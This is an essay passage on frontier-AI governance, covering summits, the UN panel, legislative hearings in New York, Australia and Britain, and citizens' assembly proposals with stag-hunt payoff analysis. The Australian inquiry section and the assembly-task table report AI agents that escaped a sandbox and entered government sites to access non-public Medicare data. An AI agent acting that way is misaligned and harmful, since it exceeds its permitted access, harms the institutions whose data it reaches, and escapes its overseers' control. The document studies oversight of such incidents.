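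At Bletchley, developers agreed in front of many governments that Britain's new AI Safety Institute could test their models before release, but none of those governments could enforce the agreement. By 2024 MPs were hearing that some developers had not provided access. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developer that had refused and publish the developer's reasons.

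Later hosts invited a wider range of participants and broadened the agenda. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set limits beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model. Some of these companies' frameworks later scored poorly on defining an acceptable level of risk.

Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the French organisers consulted more than 10,000 people online. This was the closest ordinary citizens came to a formal role in the early summits, but they could not question developers, and delegations did not have to respond to them. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

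India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The public could visit a large exhibition to see products and talk to the people showing them, but governments and their invited guests did the official business elsewhere.

Summits also create close working relationships between officials and companies. Matt Clifford, who had helped to prepare Bletchley as the prime minister's representative, later took a global lobbying role with Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, and asked how the government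 would prevent commercially valuable information from being shared. The appointment gives outsiders a reason to want a fuller record of how organisers choose summit guests and topics, though it does not show that Clifford favoured Anthropic in 2023.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific body and a political meeting that were meant to work together. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write a yearly report on the evidence. They may present findings relevant to policy but may not recommend policies. Governments and other participants discuss the evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel produced its first report for that meeting.

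The UN panel's rules protect the independence of its members better than the rules of most forums in this field. More than 2,600 people applied in an open call. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly approved the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, voted against.

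The panel is weaker at gathering evidence because it cannot order developers to hand over records. On a matter such as the Hugging Face break-in, it depends on published research and whatever the companies choose to release. It is also not allowed to consider military uses of AI.

Governments lead the Dialogue and two ambassadors chair it, but companies and civil-society groups can take part. An organisation with a small budget may have an equal right to attend, but it cannot send experts to every session as a large company can. Ordinary people can follow the public sessions, but the Dialogue does not offer them seats by lottery and has no procedure for making a developer answer them.

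### The New York subpoenas

The New York City Council took a different approach. Its power to issue subpoenas was rarely used by earlier councils, and Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, had not used it in her first eight months, according to City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026). That changed within weeks. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, and later reports give the sequence:

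- From 15 to 17 September, Menin wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company formed when SpaceX merged with xAI.
- By the deadline of 25 September, Meta had agreed to testify, and Google and Anthropic had declined.
- Menin then authorised subpoenas for the four companies that had not agreed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accepted on 27 September, the day before the Council was due to serve them.
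- On 28 September the Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, which had not replied.
- On 5 October the other four companies testified. SpaceXAI sent a letter saying it wanted to work with the city, but no witness.

The Council announced that it would ask a state court to enforce the subpoena. SpaceXAI agreed to testify two days later, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*.

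Anthropic's first refusal is striking because its chief executive had called for outside scrutiny of developers less than two weeks before the deadline. The company may have objected to the date or to being questioned by a city, but despite its public support for oversight, it came to this hearing only after a threat.

The New York City Council's hearing on 5 October lasted nearly ten hours, and all 51 council members could take part. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. The Council also called city officials and three former employees of developers: Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI.

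According to Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026), the former employees described a reckless culture in companies racing to build something they did not know how to control. Coxon thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. The company witnesses, by contrast, said that their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were focused on safety.

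Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". She said OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

Nobody has measured that probability, so any number given under oath would have been a guess, though Menin's impatience is understandable. Council members could have tested the standard Dwyer stated by asking what OpenAI counts as an extremely strong case, who in the company decides, and whether it had made such a case before the July tests.

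Menin also asked the four companies to commit under oath not to release a model that failed an internal or outside safety test, according to EFE's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York*. Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying under oath, but a company that makes a sincere promise and later abandons it has not lied, so an oath adds less to a commitment than to an account of past events.

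Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who handles government affairs for SpaceXAI, testified by video on 16 October. EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* reports that a former employee, Devin Kim, told the same committee that the company had allowed what it considered tasteful nudes. Castillo Madrid would not discuss Kim's dismissal. Menin said that the company's Grok system had taken only seconds to generate sexualised images with her face, and that the testimony about safety was not credible.

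Council members could check this dispute for themselves because Grok was on the market. But they would have needed documents as well as witnesses to check a claim about what had happened inside a developer's training run, where the break-ins had started.

The hearing also covered ten bills. The main one would bar companies from selling or deploying an AI system in the city unless a third party has validated it and it has a switch that lets a person shut it down. Others would give whistleblowers a share of any fines, let residents sue over weak safeguards, and require city contractors to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.

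The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the whole package in written testimony. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued that terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" were broad enough to cover routine office software. He also wrote that several bills would make companies comply with standards that do not yet exist, and that New York State's RAISE Act might make the city's rules unnecessary. A company cannot prepare for a validation whose criteria nobody has written, but that is a reason to write the criteria, not necessarily to drop the bill. The Council does not appear to have voted on the package by early December.

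### OpenAI's apology in Australia

On 6 October, a day after the New York hearing, OpenAI appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry. Its agents had entered several Australian government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that the agents had accessed non-public Medicare data on 18 June and that OpenAI learned of this in August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. It said that the agents had seen no personal health records.

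The inquiry's committee had 12 members from the governing party, the opposition and the independents. Sam Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, from the United States. Kwon opened with an apology. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but had since learned to notify people even with partial information. He agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

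That concession is a stronger argument for mandatory reporting than a general warning about AI, because it means the Australian government depended on OpenAI to learn that the company's agents had broken in. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents, in a review that went back to November 2025.

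Other developers also faced questions. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. The committee could not verify this at the time. Microsoft and Google also sent executives, and artists' groups gave evidence against letting developers train on artists' work without permission.

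OpenAI said it would support a law on reporting incidents. The government was already considering one, had set up a taskforce to investigate the breaches, and was examining whether they had broken Australian law. The hearing therefore added admissions and OpenAI's endorsement to work the government had already begun.

### The British hearing and the call for a regulator

A week later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned four developers, all of which attended by invitation. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included its letters to the companies and examples of questions MPs might ask, such as whether developers should decide for themselves which models need independent testing.

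Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first on 13 October. MPs put their evidence to the companies straight afterwards and then heard from officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This order let MPs ask about the allegations while they were fresh and MPs could still quote the former employees accurately.

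The companies disagreed on the record about regulation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), Anthropic said that safety rules should be mandatory, while OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reports. Google DeepMind said only that its priority was work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing sector regulators. A month earlier, however, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had found gaps because no single body coordinated those regulators.

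The American public learned of a similar split at the first Insight Forum only from an anonymous source. British voters could watch this one and ask Google and Meta why they had stopped short of supporting a law.

OpenAI and Anthropic also told MPs what they would do if British intelligence or the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) warned that a model was dangerous. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI said it could halt training or deployment, and Anthropic said it would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that they did not always control models that ran on other companies' computers, which means they may be unable to shut those models down.

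The most useful admissions came from officials. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, said it could not block the release of a model it considered dangerous. Cat Little, the senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for now, which meant the government still relied on companies to hand over their models almost three years after Bletchley.

Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, told Wired that he had wanted to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted, so he seems to have had a conclusion in mind when he called the hearing. That does not make the officials' admissions less true, but it is a reason to check whether the committee's report treated the companies' arguments fairly.

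The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs from three parties, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, five weeks after the session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarised the ten gaps the committee found, including the lack of any legal power to examine models, verify developers' claims or halt unsafe work. The committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session and for a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, with the power to pause dangerous training and block releases.

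Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The committee also said the public is entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. It did not want developers to set the limits, but most people would learn about them without helping to set them.

By convention the government replies to such a report within two months, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced a Cabinet committee on AI on 30 November and promised to put AI safety first during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It is unclear whether the October hearing influenced him. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* refers to his recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and with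 Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who spoke to him in private. They head two of the laboratories whose employees the committee had questioned in public.

### Whether the power to compel matters more than balance

Subpoena power may matter more to a convener than a balanced guest list. In New York, three developers agreed to testify only when the Council was about to subpoena them, and a fourth agreed only after the Council announced legal action. The Insight Forums had a fairly mixed guest list, but the public heard almost nothing from the guests.

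The other two hearings complicate this. All four developers accepted the British invitation. In Australia, OpenAI made more specific admissions than any that AP reported from New York, and it sent its witness from another country, where an Australian summons would have been hard to enforce. But the prime minister had already exposed the breaches, and his government was considering new rules and possible legal action, so OpenAI had strong reasons to appear cooperative. Public anger and the prospect of regulation can partly substitute for a subpoena if somebody already knows what went wrong.

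The person in charge of a company does not always attend. Altman stayed away from Sydney, and Mark Zuckerberg refused to appear before a Commons committee in 2018. The New York Council also let the companies choose their witnesses. Compelling a company to attend is of limited use if it can send someone who doesn't know the answer, so a council that wants to learn about a break-in should summon the responsible engineer or manager by name.

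A subpoena also doesn't help questioners recognise a poor answer. Council members and MPs relied on former employees for that, and those witnesses came because they were invited. If New York had compelled five developers to testify and called nobody else, it might have spent most of the day listening to prepared statements about safety. Schumer did invite informed critics to the Insight Forums, but their presence was of little use because he had them give short speeches instead of cross-examining the executives.

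The claim is therefore right about facts that only a developer holds. Independent professors cannot report what is in OpenAI's logs, however many of them a convener invites. The claim is much less convincing about questions of value, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research. A subpoena doesn't help there because the developer has no secret answer to disclose. The result depends heavily on who takes part, and in all three hearings politicians asked the questions.

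The power to compel documents would help a forum establish the facts more than the power to compel witnesses. California has subpoenaed records from OpenAI and says it received blog posts and redacted messages. A forum would need a court ready to enforce its demands, and probably an independent specialist to read the documents. SpaceXAI answered the New York subpoena with a letter, and provided a witness only after the Council threatened to go to court.

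## Proposals for an independent citizens' assembly on frontier AI

At the hearings in New York, Sydney and London, politicians questioned the developers while the public watched. In a citizens' assembly on frontier AI, members of the public selected by lottery would ask the questions. Introducing an interview with Audrey Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) notes that demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls only broadly indicate how people would judge particular proposals. An assembly could go into far more detail than a poll.

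### The case for a lottery

A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, so a large enough group should resemble the population it comes from. If 60% of the public hold an opinion, they would fail to form a majority in a perfectly random group of 100 only about 3% of the time. The group would also almost certainly include someone from any minority that makes up a tenth of the population.

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argue that the varied experience of randomly selected people leads to recommendations that better match the wider public's preferences and are more likely to be accepted. They cite nearly 600 cases of deliberation by such groups that the OECD recorded over 20 years.

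In practice, lotteries are less random than this. According to Tang's account on SayIt, a public archive of speeches, Taiwan's government recruited its assembly on online scams by texting 200,000 random phone numbers. Thousands of people volunteered, and the organisers chose 447 who matched the population's demographics. Probably only a few per cent of those contacted wanted to take part, so the group may have leaned towards people interested in the subject, as Meta's 2023 forum did.

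The other argument for a lottery is that it changes members' incentives. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the organisation DemocracyNext, says in Stefanotti's podcast *Citizens Assemblies* that assembly members cannot seek re-election, so they need no campaign money and can think beyond the next vote. This matters for AI because the industry has spent money on the 2026 midterms, and a super PAC cannot threaten assembly members with electoral defeat.

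The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims more broadly that random selection "shields against capture". Random selection protects only membership, which is one of the seven lines of independence. Members don't run campaigns that a developer could finance, but a developer could still influence the assembly by supplying all its witnesses.

### The people the lottery leaves out

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such assemblies the power to decide. She argues that when members learn and change their minds, as supporters hope, they stop thinking like the population they came from. Outsiders who still disagree did not vote for the members, cannot remove them and have not heard what they heard. A binding decision would require these outsiders to obey because people who used to share their opinion have changed it. Lafont calls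 this blind deference and thinks it is incompatible with citizens governing themselves.

Members of Taiwan's assembly, for example, became much less keen on making platforms disclose how their algorithms work. A Taiwanese voter who still wanted disclosure would have had to trust that the members changed their minds for good reasons.

A jury applies an existing law to one case, and voters can replace the legislators who wrote that law, so the fact that people already defer to juries gives defenders of an assembly only limited support. Publishing the evidence and the members' reasons helps more because outsiders can check them, though few people will read several weekends of transcripts.

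Another reply to Lafont's objection is that people who have to defer to someone might reasonably prefer an assembly to the developers who now decide how fast frontier AI advances. Nobody elected those developers, and they do not publish most of what they know. The objection is still a good reason not to treat the assembly's decision as the whole public's.

Lafont thinks assemblies can still usefully challenge a careless majority, keep watch on officials or raise a neglected subject, provided the wider public then takes up the debate. Ireland has come close to this by following assemblies with referendums, which let people who disagreed with an assembly vote against its conclusions. In 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved legalising abortion, as an assembly had recommended. In 2024 voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments on the family and care that came out of another assembly's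 work, although the government had changed the wording.

The objection is most serious for a global assembly with binding powers, because no worldwide referendum exists. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, which proposes such an assembly, cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping" to set AI rules. This is evidence that Americans would welcome a panel's advice, but not that they would obey a panel made up mostly of foreigners.

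Farrell and Han object in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* that temporary samples of citizens distract from the lasting groups that keep a democracy stable. France's experience gives their objection some support.

### What happened to France's climate proposals

President Macron convened the Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. The state paid for it, and the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an advisory body established by the constitution, hosted it. The organisers recruited 150 people through random telephone numbers and balanced the group by age, sex, education, occupation and place of residence.

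The members met in seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. They were asked to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They split into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Experts gave evidence, and lawyers helped the members turn their ideas into draft legal texts. The members produced 149 proposals.

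Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He rejected three when he received them: a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, a 4% tax on large dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. Macron also proposed a referendum to add environmental protection to the first article of the constitution, but dropped it when the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

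In February 2021 the members met again to judge the government's response, and gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The mark is harsh compared with having no convention, since a law followed that contained versions of many of their ideas, but it is easier to understand when the response is compared with Macron's promise. The convention's recommendations were never binding, although One Project describes them that way. Macron's promise was political, and parliament had not made it.

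The government had also fixed the emissions target before the members arrived, so they could decide only how to share the burden of meeting it. Frontier AI has no agreed target, because people disagree about how much risk to accept and how fast to develop the technology.

### Four tasks for an assembly

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), a post for an online forum, separates four tasks that arguments about whether ordinary people can handle AI often treat as one. The table applies them to the events of July 2026.

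| Task | Example | Suited to lay citizens? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values and acceptable risk | How much risk of escape is acceptable when developers test agents that attack computers? | Yes. The answer depends on what people are willing to risk and for what benefit. |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | How did OpenAI's agents get out of the sandbox? | No. The work is urgent and needs specialists, and the details could help someone repeat the attack. |
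| Choosing an emergency response | Should officials disconnect a data centre tonight? | Not on the night, but citizens can set limits for officials in advance. |
| Reviewing whether institutions acted properly | Did OpenAI wait too long before telling the Australian government? | Yes. Members compare conduct with agreed rules and have time to hear both sides. |

Neither experts nor lay people have special skill in deciding how much danger people should live with. An engineer may know far more than a nurse about how AI agents escape and still have no better claim to decide how much danger the nurse should accept. An assembly's slowness is also an advantage here, because people need time to work out what they think about a trade-off they have never considered.

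Diagnosis is different because it has a correct answer that most people lack the training to find. Hugging Face's investigators had to trace thousands of steps by the agents. A panel of 100 citizens would have had to wait for someone else to do this, while the attackers might still have been inside.

Xiyue proposes that an assembly decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. It could, for example, allow them to disconnect a data centre for 72 hours without asking a court, but require them to publish their reasons within a week. Officials could then act at once in an emergency, and an assembly could later review whether they kept to these limits.

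The tasks are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Members might accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster each year, but nobody can yet show that a model meets such a standard. They would do better to decide what a developer has to prove before release, and what happens if it can't. Members also can't judge whether OpenAI was slow to report a breach until they know when its staff learned of it. An assembly therefore needs technical investigators who work for it, and not for the developer, for both of the tasks that suit it.

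Setting a waiting period combines two of the tasks. Specialists can say whether a proper test takes 14 days or 90, but the public should decide whether to accept a hurried test or wait longer for a medicine.

### Landemore and Tang's argument

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang published their proposal on 23 September 2026, 11 days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing. They give an assembly a job that is missing from Xiyue's list, which is to help rivals trust one another. Landemore and Tang's argument has six steps:

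1. Developers race because each expects the others to keep going, and the United States and China race for the same reason. The two races are linked, because "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument in America against binding rules.
2. Each side would gain more from a shared slowdown than from a temporary lead, because the race could ruin everyone, including the leader.
3. They therefore race out of distrust. If each could be confident that the others were slowing down, it would slow down too, without a world authority to force it.
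4. Such confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe.
5. Evaluators cannot be that witness if the laboratories engage them and define the thresholds they use.
6. A citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and national governments could be.

The second and third steps describe what game theorists call a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them all for days, only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so he leaves only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

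A slowdown need not cover all uses of AI. In a television interview two days before the essay appeared, summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang wanted well-understood uses, such as translation, to keep accelerating and to receive the computing power meant for unknown territory. Tang also wanted every check on AI to be open, so that people can verify what the systems are doing.

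In a 2023 article, Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota described how a global assembly might be organised. The United Nations would commission it, and local assemblies would meet alongside it. The global assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and a universal bill of rights, while the local ones would write policies for their own countries. Separate groups, including former assembly members from richer and poorer countries, would design and run the process.

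Those groups would also include "leaders in AI". If this meant executives of AI developers, they would gain some control over the agenda, and the assembly would no longer be fully independent of the developers.

The proposal's supporters also have ties to the industry, which they have disclosed. Landemore advised OpenAI's grant programme, which the 2023 article praised, and received research support from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife. Sorota worked at Schmidt Futures, and Tang is a research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project, which has run exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties don't weaken the argument, but anyone choosing the assembly's organisers should ask about such ties.

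### The stag hunt in numbers

The argument is easier to test with made-up payoffs. Two rivals each choose to pace themselves or to race. The table shows the payoffs for one of them, with higher numbers being better.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A player does best by matching its rival, whether the rival paces or races, so what it should do depends on how much it trusts the rival. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will pace.

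- The expected result of pacing is 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*.
- The expected result of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.
- Pacing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means that *p* must be greater than 2/3.

A player who thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will pace expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If a trustworthy witness raised that estimate to 80%, the player would expect 3.2 from pacing and 2.8 from racing, so it would pace. Nobody would have to be punished or become more generous. Landemore and Tang have this role in mind for verification and a witness.

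Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the leader gains a large and lasting advantage. Racing then has an expected result of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Pacing would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a player certain that its rival would pace would get 4 by pacing and 5 by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness can solve in a single round.

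Even in a stag hunt, cooperation gets harder with more players. Suppose there are five developers and a single one that races spoils the slowdown for the others. A developer that paces then needs all four of its rivals to pace too. If the rivals choose independently, each must be about 90% likely to pace for the probability that all four do to exceed two-thirds.

Tang's idea of moving computing power to safer uses would help because a company that paced alone would still have something to sell. If this raised its payoff from 0 to 1, the company would need to be only 50% confident that a single rival would also pace, rather than 67%.

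### Whether the race is really a stag hunt

The choice between 3 and 5 depends on what players think a lead is worth, and on how likely they think it is that racing ends in disaster. Suppose a lead is worth 5 if all goes well, and a catastrophe counts as −15. A player who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% values racing alone at 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3, and is in a stag hunt. A player who puts it near zero values racing alone at 5, and is in a prisoner's dilemma. (The other payoffs stay the same.)

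On these figures, Aaron Scher's median researcher and Clément Delangue would be playing different strategic games. Two governments might be too. If so, better evidence of the danger could slow the race more than better evidence of what the rival is doing.

As evidence that AI companies are in a stag hunt, Landemore and Tang cite the fact that three chief executives agreed on pacing within hours, and that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for an international slowdown. But a company gives up little by saying it would slow down if everyone else did, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, because it gains if others believe it. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next training run is better evidence because the company gave something up without waiting for its rivals, though a six-week delay doesn't show whether it would give up a year's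 lead.

There is less evidence about the two governments. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, notes that Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. They reached this agreement without an assembly, but neither had wanted to delegate those decisions anyway. Agreeing to slow down frontier AI would mean giving up something both want.

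The prisoner's dilemma is less hopeless if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose they choose again every few months, and cheating is always discovered before the next choice. A cheat gets 5 instead of 4 once, then 2 instead of 4 in every later round because the rival stops cooperating. Honest pacing is the better plan for anyone who values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Verification is therefore useful in both games.

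This works only if there is a next round that matters. Some people expect AI that improves itself to make the first large lead permanent. A government that believed this would not be deterred by the loss of later cooperation. Deterring it would take a penalty large enough to bring the value of racing alone below 4, such as losing access to advanced chips. The Korea Times argues that voluntary pledges should lead to binding rules and an international enforcement body. Landemore and Tang are right that a stag hunt does not need such a body, but relying on assurance alone would be risky while the value of a lead is so uncertain.

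### Whether an assembly could be the witness

Confirming that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace requires knowing what is running in its data centres, including any it has not declared. Assembly members, such as a teacher from Lagos or a bus driver from Lima, cannot check this themselves. They would rely on inspectors, so the assembly's conclusions would be only as reliable as the inspectors' access allowed. A government that distrusts the inspectors gains little when an assembly repeats their findings.

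Independence alone would not make the assembly credible to both the United States and China. A 200-member assembly that matched the world's population would have about 35 members from China, 35 from India and eight from the United States. The United States holds about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times, and its officials might not accept a body in which Americans had 4% of the seats. They might also suspect Beijing of pressuring the members who lived in China, and Chinese officials could suspect Washington of pressuring the American members.

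Landemore and Tang's criticism of company-appointed evaluators is sound, but there are other ways to address it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports on the FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democratic and one Republican member of Congress that would embed outside evaluators in frontier laboratories. OpenAI supports the bill. It is still undecided who would license and pay the evaluators. If a public body did, American developers would have more reason to believe reports about one another. Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, adds that testers cannot change what companies do unless someone can act on the findings.

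A law like this would not reassure China, because American inspectors would be checking American companies. Reassuring China would probably require inspectors whom both governments accept, as in arms control.

An assembly could still set the threshold at which a model in such a system requires extra caution. The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds, but there is no common benchmark. If people with no stake in any company set the threshold, it would at least not look like a rival's attempt to gain an advantage. An assembly could also question the inspectors in public and report whether anyone had obstructed them. These are two of Xiyue's tasks, setting acceptable risk and reviewing institutions, and both suit lay citizens much better than monitoring data centres does.

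### Three other plans

Other proposals give citizens different roles. They can be compared by who would call the assembly, who would sit in it, what it could do and who would fund it.

| Plan | Convener | Members | Powers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang | The UN, in their 2023 article | People who represent humanity's diversity | To be a witness that all sides trust | Public authorities, in Landemore's August plan |
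| Frazier's council | A US federal body could recall it | 100 Americans, selected by lottery for two years | To choose three model constitutions, which federal contracts would then require | Presumably the federal government |
| One Project's Global AI Assembly | A new international organisation | Citizens selected by lottery, at several levels | To set goals and limits, which governments would enforce | Unsettled, though the organisation could hold shares in AI companies |
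| Citizens' Track | Its supporters want a place for it in international AI governance | Community assemblies and a global group | To advise | A non-profit hosts it for now |

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (June 2026), Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council to choose among documents like the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. After three months of briefing, members would select three constitutions from those submitted by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test models trained on each one. Developers could ignore the council, but models trained on other constitutions would not qualify for federal contracts.

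The plan's main advantage is that the council's decisions would take effect without further decisions by others. Members of France's citizens' assembly needed a president and a parliament to act on their proposals, while a government buyer would only have to check which constitution a model followed. Frazier also expects large companies and non-profits to prefer models that meet the same standard. Developers would keep some choice because the council would approve three constitutions.

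The council would be less independent than it looks. Experts from government and industry would prepare its briefing, so developers would influence what members knew before they started. At least at first, members would select constitutions rather than write them, so they would depend on what others submitted. A two-year term would give the 100 members time to learn, but it would also give lobbyists time to get to know them.

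The council's agenda would also be narrow. A constitution governs how a model behaves, so the council could not decide whether a developer should build or release the model. A procurement rule also might not have applied to the model in July's break-in, an unreleased one that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

One Project has the most ambitious plan. It wants the public to set AI's rules and goals, share in its profits and own part of the AI companies. Its Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Citizens' assemblies would set the goals and limits, and an expert body accountable to them would turn these into technical standards. One Project's co-founder, Justin Rosenstein, also co-founded the software company Asana and was an early product leader at Facebook.

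National governments and other institutions would handle enforcement through chip controls, regulation, taxes, lawsuits and public shareholdings. One Project says that China would not have to join, because a few democratic states control the supply of advanced chips. This addresses the prisoner's dilemma, since a developer that cannot buy chips gains little by racing. But it gives up the mutually trusted witness that Landemore and Tang want, because officials in Beijing would hardly trust one that belonged to an organisation enforcing chip controls against them.

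The IAEA is also a weaker precedent than One Project suggests. It works through agreements with governments, and a board of governments oversees it, with no citizens' assembly directing its inspections.

Public ownership would also give GAIA's organisation a financial interest in the outcome of its own assemblies. If it held shares in developers, it would gain when their products sold well, and a strict limit on releases could reduce its income. One Project intends the shares to give the public control from inside the companies, but the same organisation would then be responsible for both the limits and the investment. A separate fund could hold the shares instead.

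One Project responds to concerns about delay by saying that an assembly can produce policy in weeks. That might be possible for a single question if the materials are ready, but members of France's assembly took nearly nine months to address a broad question.

### What has begun

The plans of Frazier, One Project, and Landemore and Tang are still proposals, but the Citizens' Track on AI has started as a campaign. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body), the Global Citizens' Assembly and the AI & Democracy Foundation. Connected by Data, a non-profit, serves as its secretariat until another host takes over.

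In July 2026, the month of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the campaign launched a white paper and later published recommendations for the next Dialogue. Tim Davies argues in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that AI policy will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people it affects help to shape it. In September the campaign scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities to hold their own assemblies.

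This approach is slower and less ambitious than a global assembly with inspectors, but communities can begin without a treaty. They could also keep meeting, which might satisfy Farrell and Han more than a single large event would. The weakness of this approach is that communities can send their conclusions about frontier AI to the UN, but no developer or government has promised to answer.

Organisers piloted a global assembly of randomly selected citizens online around the 2021 UN climate conference. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021 and 2022, included four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens and showed that people can deliberate across languages. Those citizens shared institutions that could act on their advice, but Americans and Chinese have no such institutions in common.

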